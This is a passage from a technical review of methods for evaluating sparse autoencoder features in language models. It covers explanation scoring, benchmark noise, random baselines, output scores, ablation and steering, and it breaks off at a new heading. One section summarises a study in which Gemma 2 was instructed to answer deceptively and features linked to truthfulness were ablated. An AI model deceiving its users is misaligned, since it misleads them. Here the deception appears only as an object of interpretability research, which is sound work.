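A feature can score low because the model that wrote its explanation is weak. On one layer of Gemma 2, He and colleagues measured how often text written from an explanation activates the feature. The score was 21.0 when GPT-4o-mini, the default explainer on the public feature browser Neuronpedia, wrote the explanations, and 40.0 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them. An engineer should therefore try a stronger explainer before rejecting a feature for a low score.

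van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored about 250 features per experiment on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the pipeline changes. An ICC near 1 means that the same features score well every time, and they treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the scores of different features differ no more than repeated scores of the same feature. These are their results for Pythia-160M:

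| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Body of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Drawing different examples from the same text was enough to change which features scored well. The top ten features by simulation or detection score on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. This instability was not visible in the average scores, since the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different bodies of text.

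The design of the SAE mattered much less. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. On Apertus, the design's largest share was 11%, for detection scores, while the choice of text accounted for 50%. If two papers use different pipelines, a difference between their explanation scores is weak evidence of which SAE is better.

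Some of this instability may reflect real differences between the texts. A feature for program code should score differently on code and on encyclopedia articles, though that can't explain why scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text. Some of the instability may also come from small samples. Each body of text had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 would be active on only about 32 tokens. Scores based on much more text should be steadier.

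### High scores without reading the explanation

The way a pipeline builds its test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked for this in 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. Chen reconstructed the marks, which the site had not kept, and found that inactive examples had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. Within a run, every inactive example had the same number of marks. A rule that answers "inactive" whenever it finds that number had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the runs. This rule needs to know the number in advance, but a rule without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges.

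Neuronpedia's stored snippets have a similar problem when researchers use them for simulation. The site cuts 17-token snippets around the strongest activation, so 91% of active examples peak on the middle token. Predicting activity only on that token, regardless of the text, gives an average correlation of 0.732.

Chen also trained a small language model to predict which tokens in the stored snippets were active. On features it had not seen in training, the model scored 0.526 with the explanations. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% as high, so it could get most of its score without them.

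The 83% figure is consistent with judges using explanations. The model trained with explanations kept only 12% of its score when given a blank one, though blanks were also unfamiliar input. Large judges seem to make little use of the marks. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing examples so that active and inactive ones had the same pattern of marks. The rules based on marks fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001.

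It is less clear whether the clues change which features look best. For 49 features, one judge's scores on the stored snippets had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on freshly cut passages, and a preregistered test found no evidence that the clues had reordered the features. But the test also failed to detect a clue that Chen had planted, so its result doesn't rule out reordering. Chen doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong.

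The paper proposes four checks:

1. Report the best score that a rule can reach without the explanation next to every explanation score.
2. Cut passages at random positions, so that the peak can be anywhere, and include the model's start-of-text token when recomputing activations. Without that token, recomputed activations for the stored snippets had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.98 with it.
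3. Draw the marks for inactive examples from the same distribution as those for active ones.
4. For simulation scores, report separately how well the judge predicts differences between tokens in the same passage.

The last check is necessary because the correlation pools tokens from all passages. A judge can score well just by recognizing which passages are active and giving every token in a passage the same value. On an OpenAI test set for 400 GPT-2 neurons, predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it scored 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions scored 0.160.

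Chen also requires a comparison with a shuffled explanation, one that belongs to another feature. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. This control takes few resources, and engineers can use it on a single feature. If a feature scores about as well with other features' explanations as with its own, its score is no evidence for its label.

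### Scoring a feature without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, evaluate features without an explainer. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't. In their main test, intruder detection, the judge sees four passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. The four active passages come from the same decile of activation values. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

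People picked the intruder 64% of the time on 105 features of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sample was small and expert, since these people were the paper's own authors.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, which checks whether the passages that activate a feature are close together in a small embedding model's vector space. Its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's intruder scores. The choice of judge also mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time.

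Intruder detection can also show whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. In one variant, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. When four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time, so the strong and weak activations of many features differ noticeably, as in the "court rulings" example.

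A judge might pick out the intruder without understanding the feature, because the marks are on active tokens in the four active passages but on random tokens in the intruder, where they may look odd. An engineer also needs a label to decide which feature to steer. The two kinds of score are therefore most useful together. If the judge finds the intruder easily but the explanation scores badly, the explanation is probably at fault. If both scores are low, the problem is more likely to be the feature itself.

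### Features of untrained models

A score is good evidence for a feature only if features that can't be meaningful score lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training SAEs on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose learned weights had been replaced with random ones. Some versions kept the trained embeddings. They scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge.

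For the largest model, the accuracy curves of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random embedding at each occurrence. This suggests that the random models did well because each word always had the same embedding. Even with random weights, a network then passes on information about which word is in the input, and an SAE can find a feature for that word. The label "active on the word *river*" can be perfectly accurate even though the model has learned nothing about rivers and adding the direction would have no sensible effect.

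Heap and colleagues found that a different measure did separate the models. They add up a feature's activation on each distinct token across its strongest examples, divide by the total to get shares pᵢ, and compute the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is explainable, because the control with changing embeddings also had high entropy and its features were nearly unexplainable.

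Other comparisons have found larger differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Bricken and colleagues in which explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random models at small sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ from language because a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

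Heap and colleagues argue that a high average explanation score can't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned, though they don't say that all features of trained models are artefacts. Seed stability may be a better indicator, since few features were stable across seeds in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for a random GPT-2.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They already had reason to doubt the usual scores, because SAEs in their synthetic test reconstructed activations well but missed most of the true directions. When they made all directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK found only 3 of 3,200. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where versions with random parts were as competitive with it as with the other designs.

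They tested three random baselines on real activations:

- A **frozen decoder** keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder learns.
- A **soft-frozen decoder** can move each direction, but only as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
- A **frozen encoder** keeps its random encoder weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The reported explanation scores were 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for full training. The best baseline scored 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72 for full training, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. Probing picks the feature that best separates two kinds of text and measures its accuracy as a classifier, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature values between, say, Paris and Tokyo and checks whether the model changes the country without changing other facts.

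These figures come from different baselines, as the averages over three seeds for a BatchTopK dictionary on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 show:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

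No baseline matched full training on everything. Across three settings and two designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But the differences were often small, which is a serious problem for anyone using these tests to show that a dictionary contains real features.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, while the best match among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would be only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction is very unlikely to align fully with a true feature, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests. Causal editing still scored 0.68 when they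 raised the limit to 0.95, which supports their case because it leaves a learned component of only 0.31.

### The score doesn't test the decoder

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a simpler experiment that helps explain these results. He shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each feature kept its activation values but got another feature's direction. The average explanation score stayed at 0.790, while the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

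A feature in the shuffled dictionary could have an excellent explanation about legal language, yet steering with it would add an unrelated direction. Real dictionaries aren't this bad, but hedging and a poorly chosen sparsity level can also distort a direction. The explanation score reflects this distortion only if it also changes where the feature is active.

The baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder are a weak control for explanation scores, because their encoders were free to learn and the score depends only on the encoder. A random encoder is a better control. When Chanin used random encoder weights and matched the number of active features, the average explanation score fell to 0.694. In Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder dictionary, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Explanation scores can therefore separate trained encoders from random ones on average, but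 a single feature can still get a good score by chance fairly easily.

### How much benchmark scores vary

Chanin's main subject was SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features, changing only the random seed of the test. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, two dictionaries with one run each have to differ by about

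2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

before the difference is reliable at 95% confidence. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the cutoff of the t-distribution for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
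| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The threshold of 0.016 applies to averages over 1,000 features. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features per dictionary, and in Chanin's runs of that size the standard deviation for the intact dictionary was 0.010. If Korznikov's scores were similarly noisy, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is about twice the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. Part of the gap could therefore be noise, which further weakens the evidence that full training improves explanation scores.

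A test with low noise may still fail to separate similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and the explanation score was not among them.

Two tests failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. Both are meant to check whether ablating a few features has a narrow effect:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on text in which, for example, profession and gender always go together. It then ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
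- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** ablates the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether this classifier suffers more than those for other professions.

When the tests ablated 500 features, SCR and TPP scores both fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. On synthetic data, where Chanin knew the true features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP scores at the standard setting of ten features had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how well a dictionary matched the true directions. Engineers can't rely on a published SCR or TPP score to show that ablating a dictionary's features will leave unrelated behavior intact.

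Chanin could not validate explanation scores in the same way, because the scores require natural language and his synthetic data has none. So we know how repeatable a dictionary's average explanation score is, but not how closely it tracks the dictionary's true quality.

### A score for one feature

A dictionary's average score is much more precise than the score of any single feature in it. If a feature scores 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is 0.44 to 0.97. At 80 out of 100, the interval is still 0.71 to 0.87. Both intervals are much wider than Chanin's threshold of 0.016, so the threshold doesn't help in choosing between two candidate features.

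These ranges cover only the luck of which passages the judge sees. A different draw can also lead to a different explanation. Averaging over several draws helps if single draws have some reliability to begin with. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k draws has

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores on Pythia, r is 0.18, so reaching 0.75 would require averaging 14 draws, compared with six for fuzzing. For simulation, r is slightly negative, so averaging can't be expected to help until a larger sample of text makes single draws more reliable.

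An engineer who has only a few candidates can afford a more careful test than a benchmark that covers thousands of features:

1. Collect active passages from separate documents and from every decile, and add near misses to the inactive ones.
2. Have a strong explainer write the explanation from one half of the passages and test it on the other half. Repeat this with new draws.
3. Report accuracy separately for strong activations, weak activations and near misses.
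4. Run the same test with explanations of other features, and calculate what a rule could score without any explanation.
5. Have a model write new text from the explanation and check whether it activates the feature.
6. Score a few hundred features with random encoder weights and a similar activation density in the same way, and see how many of them do better than the candidate.

Comparing a candidate feature's score with the scores of random features shows whether it is unusually high. If 30% of random features score above 0.7, as in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder dictionary, a candidate that scores 0.7 is unremarkable. A candidate that scores higher than 99% of random features has a label worth taking seriously, but in a dictionary of 73,728 random features, about 737 would score as well. An engineer who picks the highest-scoring feature from the whole dictionary therefore needs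 to test it again on new text.

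## Testing what the feature does to the model's output

An explanation score doesn't test a feature's decoder direction, so a feature may score well for detecting a concept but be unable to make the model produce it. If the model represents "the current word is *primary*" along some direction, an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by detecting this signal and writing it back, whatever the later layers do with it. Those layers might ignore the signal or use it to predict which words usually follow "primary", and neither would make the model write "primary".

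Some features mainly affect attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* identifies features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 whose directions change which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. In every set of comparisons, ablating these features changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 9 times as much as ablating control features with decoder directions of the same length. Such a feature can be important even if it doesn't promote any particular word.

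### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. Both scores start from the logit lens, a technique for reading a vector from the middle of a model as if it were the final layer's output. They apply the model's final normalisation to a feature's decoder direction, multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits. The direction would promote these tokens if no later layer changed it.

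The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. They take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and find the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = share of these peak tokens that are on the list

The output score tests whether amplifying the feature makes the listed tokens more likely:

1. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,".
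2. Raise the feature's value by ten times the largest activation value on the prompt.
3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token, and record its rank r and probability p.
4. Compute P = (1 − r/|V|) × p, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary.
5. Subtract the value of P without steering.

The rank makes little difference in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 2,560th loses only 1% of its value. The output score is therefore close to the increase in probability of the most likely listed token.

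Two features of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 show how far the scores can diverge. Feature 9508 in layer 8 has a list of variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.822, so it mostly peaks on those same words, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at high strength, the model repeated the word "school", as if it were continuing a text after "primary". Feature 8827 in layer 22, the one that promotes words about hair, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. None of its peak tokens are on its list, so someone who labelled it from activating text could easily miss its effect on the output.

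### Where output features are found

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between mostly scored low on both, possibly because many of them take part in intermediate steps or affect attention.

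The pattern may look different in other models because the input score relies on the logit lens. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so an early feature that detects "primary" also points toward "primary" under the logit lens. Llama 3.1 uses a separate matrix for each. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* found that very few early features in Llama had a coherent list of output tokens, although many matched a coherent group of input tokens. An early Llama feature could detect a word perfectly and still have an input score near zero.

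### How well the output score predicts steering

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short openings, such as "She saw a", and counted how many of the next 20 tokens were on the feature's list. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01, and dropping them raised the average by about 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the average to 1.1–1.4. Dropping random features instead made no significant difference.

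Part of this gain comes from choosing the right layers. Features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering, though the strictest thresholds still raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens, and one of the 50 openings is "In my experience,".

Better evidence comes from *AxBench*, where a judge model rates the steered text. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of the nine-billion-parameter model and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement claimed in the paper, which compares the filtered features with the benchmark's originally published results. The higher average also covers only concepts whose features passed the filter. For the other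 concepts, an engineer still has to find a different feature or method.

Selecting features by their effect on the output has also worked for reasoning strategies. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that this was 28% more precise than selecting them by how strongly they activate on keywords, though 39 to 48% of the selected features still failed to control the model's strategy. Another measure of a feature's effect on the output, Δ Token Confidence, may work better than the output score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that it selected better features on three models.

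### The limits of one word list and one prompt

The output score suits topics with their own vocabulary, such as hair or crime, but many behaviours that engineers care about have none. A feature that made a model more deceptive could change most of the model's answers and still have an output score close to zero, because it might not make any particular next word much more likely. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a feature for steering toward a topic, but only weak evidence against using one to change a broad behaviour.

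The output score can also be high for the wrong word, because any of the 20 listed tokens counts. Feature 6820 in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list and "lenses" further down. It scores 0.867 for input and 0.215 for output, but when Arad and colleagues steered with it, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses". They found that features with high input scores often promote words that tend to occur next to the concept's own words, even when their output scores are also high.

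Another weakness is that the test uses a single neutral prompt. A feature that helps to close brackets in program code may do nothing after "In my experience,", where there is no bracket to close. The strength is also fixed at ten times the largest activation on the prompt, while the best strengths for three of the paper's example features were 1.6, 4 and 6 times. A feature can therefore be scored at a strength that would ruin the text.

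An engineer with only a few candidates can correct for much of this. Computing an output score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so the engineer can test a candidate on dozens of prompts from its intended use, at several strengths, in a few minutes. The unsteered run is also worth keeping, because a listed token may already be likely without steering. If steering raised the probability of "I" from 0.30 to 0.32, leaving out the unsteered run would give a score of about 0.32 instead of 0.02. Arad and colleagues point out that it can be left out for a neutral prompt, where the listed tokens start with almost no probability.

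The word list can also come from TokenChange, a method proposed in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) that amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose probabilities change most. Unlike the logit lens, it can reveal effects that later layers create, though it still describes them one token at a time.

### How to run an ablation

Amplification shows what a feature can do at high strength, while ablation shows what it contributes at its normal strength. A sound ablation test has four steps:

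1. Collect contexts from many documents in which the feature is active.
2. Run the model on each context with and without the feature, and keep everything else the same.
3. Measure the change in the output, such as a word's logit or the share of correct answers.
4. Do the same with control features that are active about as often and as strongly.

There are two good ways to carry out the second step. One is to subtract the feature's contribution from the original activation and compare the result with the unedited model's output. The other is to run the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the reconstruction as the baseline when comparing a feature's effects across contexts.

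Either way, the two runs differ only by the feature's contribution, so the reconstruction error doesn't distort the comparison. But the reconstruction baseline measures the feature's effect in a slightly damaged model. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation is closer to actual use.

Ablation tests need controls because removing almost any active feature changes the output a little. Features chosen purely at random make poor controls, since most are inactive on any given token and ablating them there changes nothing. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of features in multiple-choice question answering, avoids this by choosing random features that are active on the test questions and ablating them where they are most active. The control's activation strength also matters. If the candidate has a value of 8 and the control a value of 0.5,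 and their decoder directions are equally long, ablating the candidate makes an edit 16 times as large.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, so the expected effect of ablation was clear. To match the controls for strength, they chose ones whose average activation was within a factor of two of the candidate's. Ablating the candidates lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model and SAE.

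Ablation lowered the word's logit much more in late layers than in early ones. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early ablations caused more disruption in the layers that followed, so a test that measures only one word's final logit can underestimate an early feature's effect.

A small effect can also mean that the model has another source for the same information. Cho and colleagues checked how far the word fell in the logit lens ranking at the layer where they removed its feature. With Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 96 to 98% of features. With two other kinds of SAE, on Gemma 2, it did so for 62 to 71%. They attribute the difference largely to how the SAEs were trained, but the Llama Scope results come only from Llama-based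 models, so the difference could instead come from the language model. Either way, a weak ablation result doesn't prove that a feature's direction is useless, because adding the direction may still have a strong effect.

### Whether the effect has a consistent direction

Averaging over contexts can hide the fact that a feature does something different in each of them. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to check for this. It measures a strict form of effect consistency:

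1. Take up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active. Features with fewer than eight usable contexts don't qualify.
2. In each context, run the model on the reconstruction without the feature and on the full reconstruction, and subtract the second set of logits from the first. A positive entry means that the feature had been holding that token back.
3. Divide each of these vectors of logit changes by its length, so that only its direction matters. Together they form a cloud of points, one for each context.
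4. Average the cosine over all pairs of contexts.

With n contexts and unit vectors v₁ to vₙ, the average is

C = (‖v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

For example, suppose a feature changes two logits in the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) in three contexts. These vectors add up to (2.4, 1.4), whose squared length is 7.72, so C = (7.72 − 3)/6 = 0.79. This is just below the minimum of 0.80 for a feature to count as having one shared direction, which the paper calls a directed ray.

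This threshold is stricter than the same number would be on Duan's measure of effect consistency, because C compares the changes with one another, while Duan's measure compares each change with the average change. If the effects are about equally large and there are many contexts, Duan's signed score is roughly the square root of C, so a C of 0.80 corresponds to a score of about 0.89.

When a cloud fails this test, FEGA checks for looser patterns. The effects might lie on one line but point both ways along it, fall into a few separate directions, or stay within a small number of dimensions. Some clouds are too spread out for any of these patterns, and others fit no category.

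Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to three SAEs for layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each with about 65,000 features. They first used features from a factual task in which the goal is to change which country the model associates with a city, without changing other facts about it. These are the results for features with enough contexts:

| Pattern of effects | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
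| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line, both ways | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several separate directions | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No category fits | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Features whose effects shared one direction made up less than 0.1% of the total for ReLU, 1.2% for TopK and 0.3% for Matryoshka. Features whose effects stayed within a few dimensions were much more common, at 14% for ReLU, 36% for TopK and 30% for Matryoshka. Editing such a feature in the same way might make the names of other countries more likely in one sentence and the names of languages more likely in another.

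The second group of features came from four tasks that require the model to use information in the prompt, such as copying a word or translating it into a language set by earlier examples. Features qualified if they were active on at least 90% of the examples the model got right, with a similar requirement for individual prompt types. A feature selected for more than one task was counted once for each. Of the 239 features, only 3 had one shared direction, another 3 had effects within a few dimensions, 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted no category.

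This makes sense if the features support an operation rather than a particular answer. A feature that helps with copying has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Both effects are useful, but no single direction in logit space describes them.

### Features that matter without a fixed direction

The features from the second group had a clear causal role in their tasks. In the Word Content task, the prompt pairs groups of words with labels, for instance "produce" and "smell" with "find". The model must then give the right label when those words appear among distractors. Hoang and colleagues ablated nine TopK features together on examples that the model had answered correctly, this time keeping the reconstruction error. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they ablated 20 control sets of nine features with similar activation frequency and strength, accuracy averaged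 93.6%.

They repeated this for all four tasks and all three SAE designs, and the selected features always caused a larger drop than the average control set. The smallest difference was for ReLU features in the copying task, where accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected features and 98.3% after ablating controls. Because they ablated the selected features jointly, the experiment doesn't show that each one is necessary.

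An engineer could therefore use these features to impair the model's ability to copy or translate. But adding a fixed direction is unlikely to make the model copy the right word, since the right word changes from prompt to prompt.

More features may be able to steer the model than the table suggests. FEGA compares changes across the whole vocabulary, while an engineer may care about only one outcome. A feature could make refusal more likely in every context and still fail the test because the other logits change in different ways. FEGA also removes features at their normal strength, and adding a feature strongly may have a more uniform effect.

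The method may also make shared directions look rarer than they are, because the scaling in step 3 gives a barely measurable effect as much weight as a large one. The paper's validation runs used 16-bit arithmetic, and rounding errors could scatter the directions of the weakest effects. This probably affects the ReLU features from the factual task most, because the selection picked 12,900 of them, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many may have little to do with countries.

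All the results come from one model and one layer, in the middle of the network, where Arad and colleagues found few features with high output scores. In later layers, a feature's effect passes through fewer layers that could vary it, so shared directions may be more common there. Many features remain unclassified, including 62% of the ReLU features in the table, and thousands more had too few contexts to test.

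### Auditing reading and writing separately

To find out how often a feature looks right but does the wrong thing, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a small artificial model with known true features. It had 32 of them in eight dimensions and represented 22 well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 learned features each, a good one with 4 active at a time and a deliberately poor one with 13. Bal then paired each of the 22 true features with the learned feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine with it, ignoring the sign, and ran three tests:

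- **Firing:** present the true feature alone 500 times and count how often the learned feature is active.
- **Ablation:** set the learned feature to zero, and divide the drop in the true feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.
- **Steering:** leave the true feature out, add the learned feature's direction with the correct sign, and compare the rise in the true feature's output with the other changes in the same way.

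In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired for their true feature, so ablating them had no effect. The same was true of 2 of the 22 in the good dictionary.

The 77% failure rate comes mostly from features that were poor matches, which are unsurprisingly silent. The paper's abstract describes it as the rate among features that had passed a common similarity test, a cosine of at least 0.90, but the detailed results mention only one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92.

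Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the computation exactly repeatable. In the poor dictionary, 18 of the 22 features passed the similarity test, and 3 of those 18 (17%) never fired. In the good dictionary, 2 of 22 (9%) again never fired. These are better estimates of how often a close match fails, though each comes from a single training run.

The silent matches in the repeat were almost perfect, with cosines from 0.986 to 0.9998. In all five cases, two true features pointed in nearly opposite directions and shared one learned feature. A learned feature's value can't be negative, so it was active for one of the two and silent for the other. For example, in the good dictionary, learned feature 78 was active every time true feature 1 was present but never for true feature 8.

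Steering toward the silent features still worked very well. Subtracting the direction of learned feature 78 raised the output of true feature 8 by 310 times the average change in other outputs. Across the five cases, this ratio ranged from 143 to 310. All five were therefore usable for steering, even though they failed as monitors. The sign matters because adding the direction would push the model toward true feature 1.

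Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with 8 positive and 8 negative prompts each. Only 7 concepts had a learned feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those never fired. Seven features are too few to estimate a failure rate for real models. The audit's main contribution is showing that what a feature reads can differ from what it writes, and explaining why.

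### Good for reading, bad for writing

The "primary" feature fails in the opposite way, since it detects its word well but can barely produce it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. They told the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true or false. They then ranked its SAE features twice, by how closely their decoder directions matched a linear probe for truth and by how sensitive the model's answer was to their values. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would predict fewer than one.

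Ablating 16 features shared by both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign of broken output. The random features are a weak control because the researchers matched only their number, not their activity. But the features that only the probe ranked highly were active enough to shift the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features, even though they affected the model much less.

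The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Ablating shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The ablation also mostly made the model say "False" more often, rather than making it honest again. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Someone who saw only the flip rate might wrongly conclude that the features control deception.

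### A separate test for each use

Each use of a feature depends on a different part of it, so evidence for one use doesn't carry over to another:

| Use | What has to be true | Suitable test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | The feature is active when the concept is present and quiet when it isn't | Labelled examples that someone chose without looking at the feature |
| Suppression by ablation | The feature is active, and the behaviour depends on it | Ablation in many contexts, with matched controls |
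| Steering by amplification | Adding the direction produces the behaviour while the text stays coherent | Amplification on prompts from the intended use, at the planned strength |

Bal's opposite pairs show that a monitor doesn't need to pass the ablation test and a steering direction doesn't need to pass the firing test.

The results apply only to the SAE and model that the engineer tested. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating ablation checks after switching to another family of SAEs, even for the same language model. Bal recommends repeating them whenever someone retrains the SAE.

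## Measuring side effects in full behavioural trials

An output test covers a few prompts and usually one kind of outcome. A feature can pass it even if steering with that feature makes the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to refuse harmless requests. To detect such side effects, an engineer has to run the steered model on the tasks it is meant to do and on other tasks that steering shouldn't affect.

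### Running a trial

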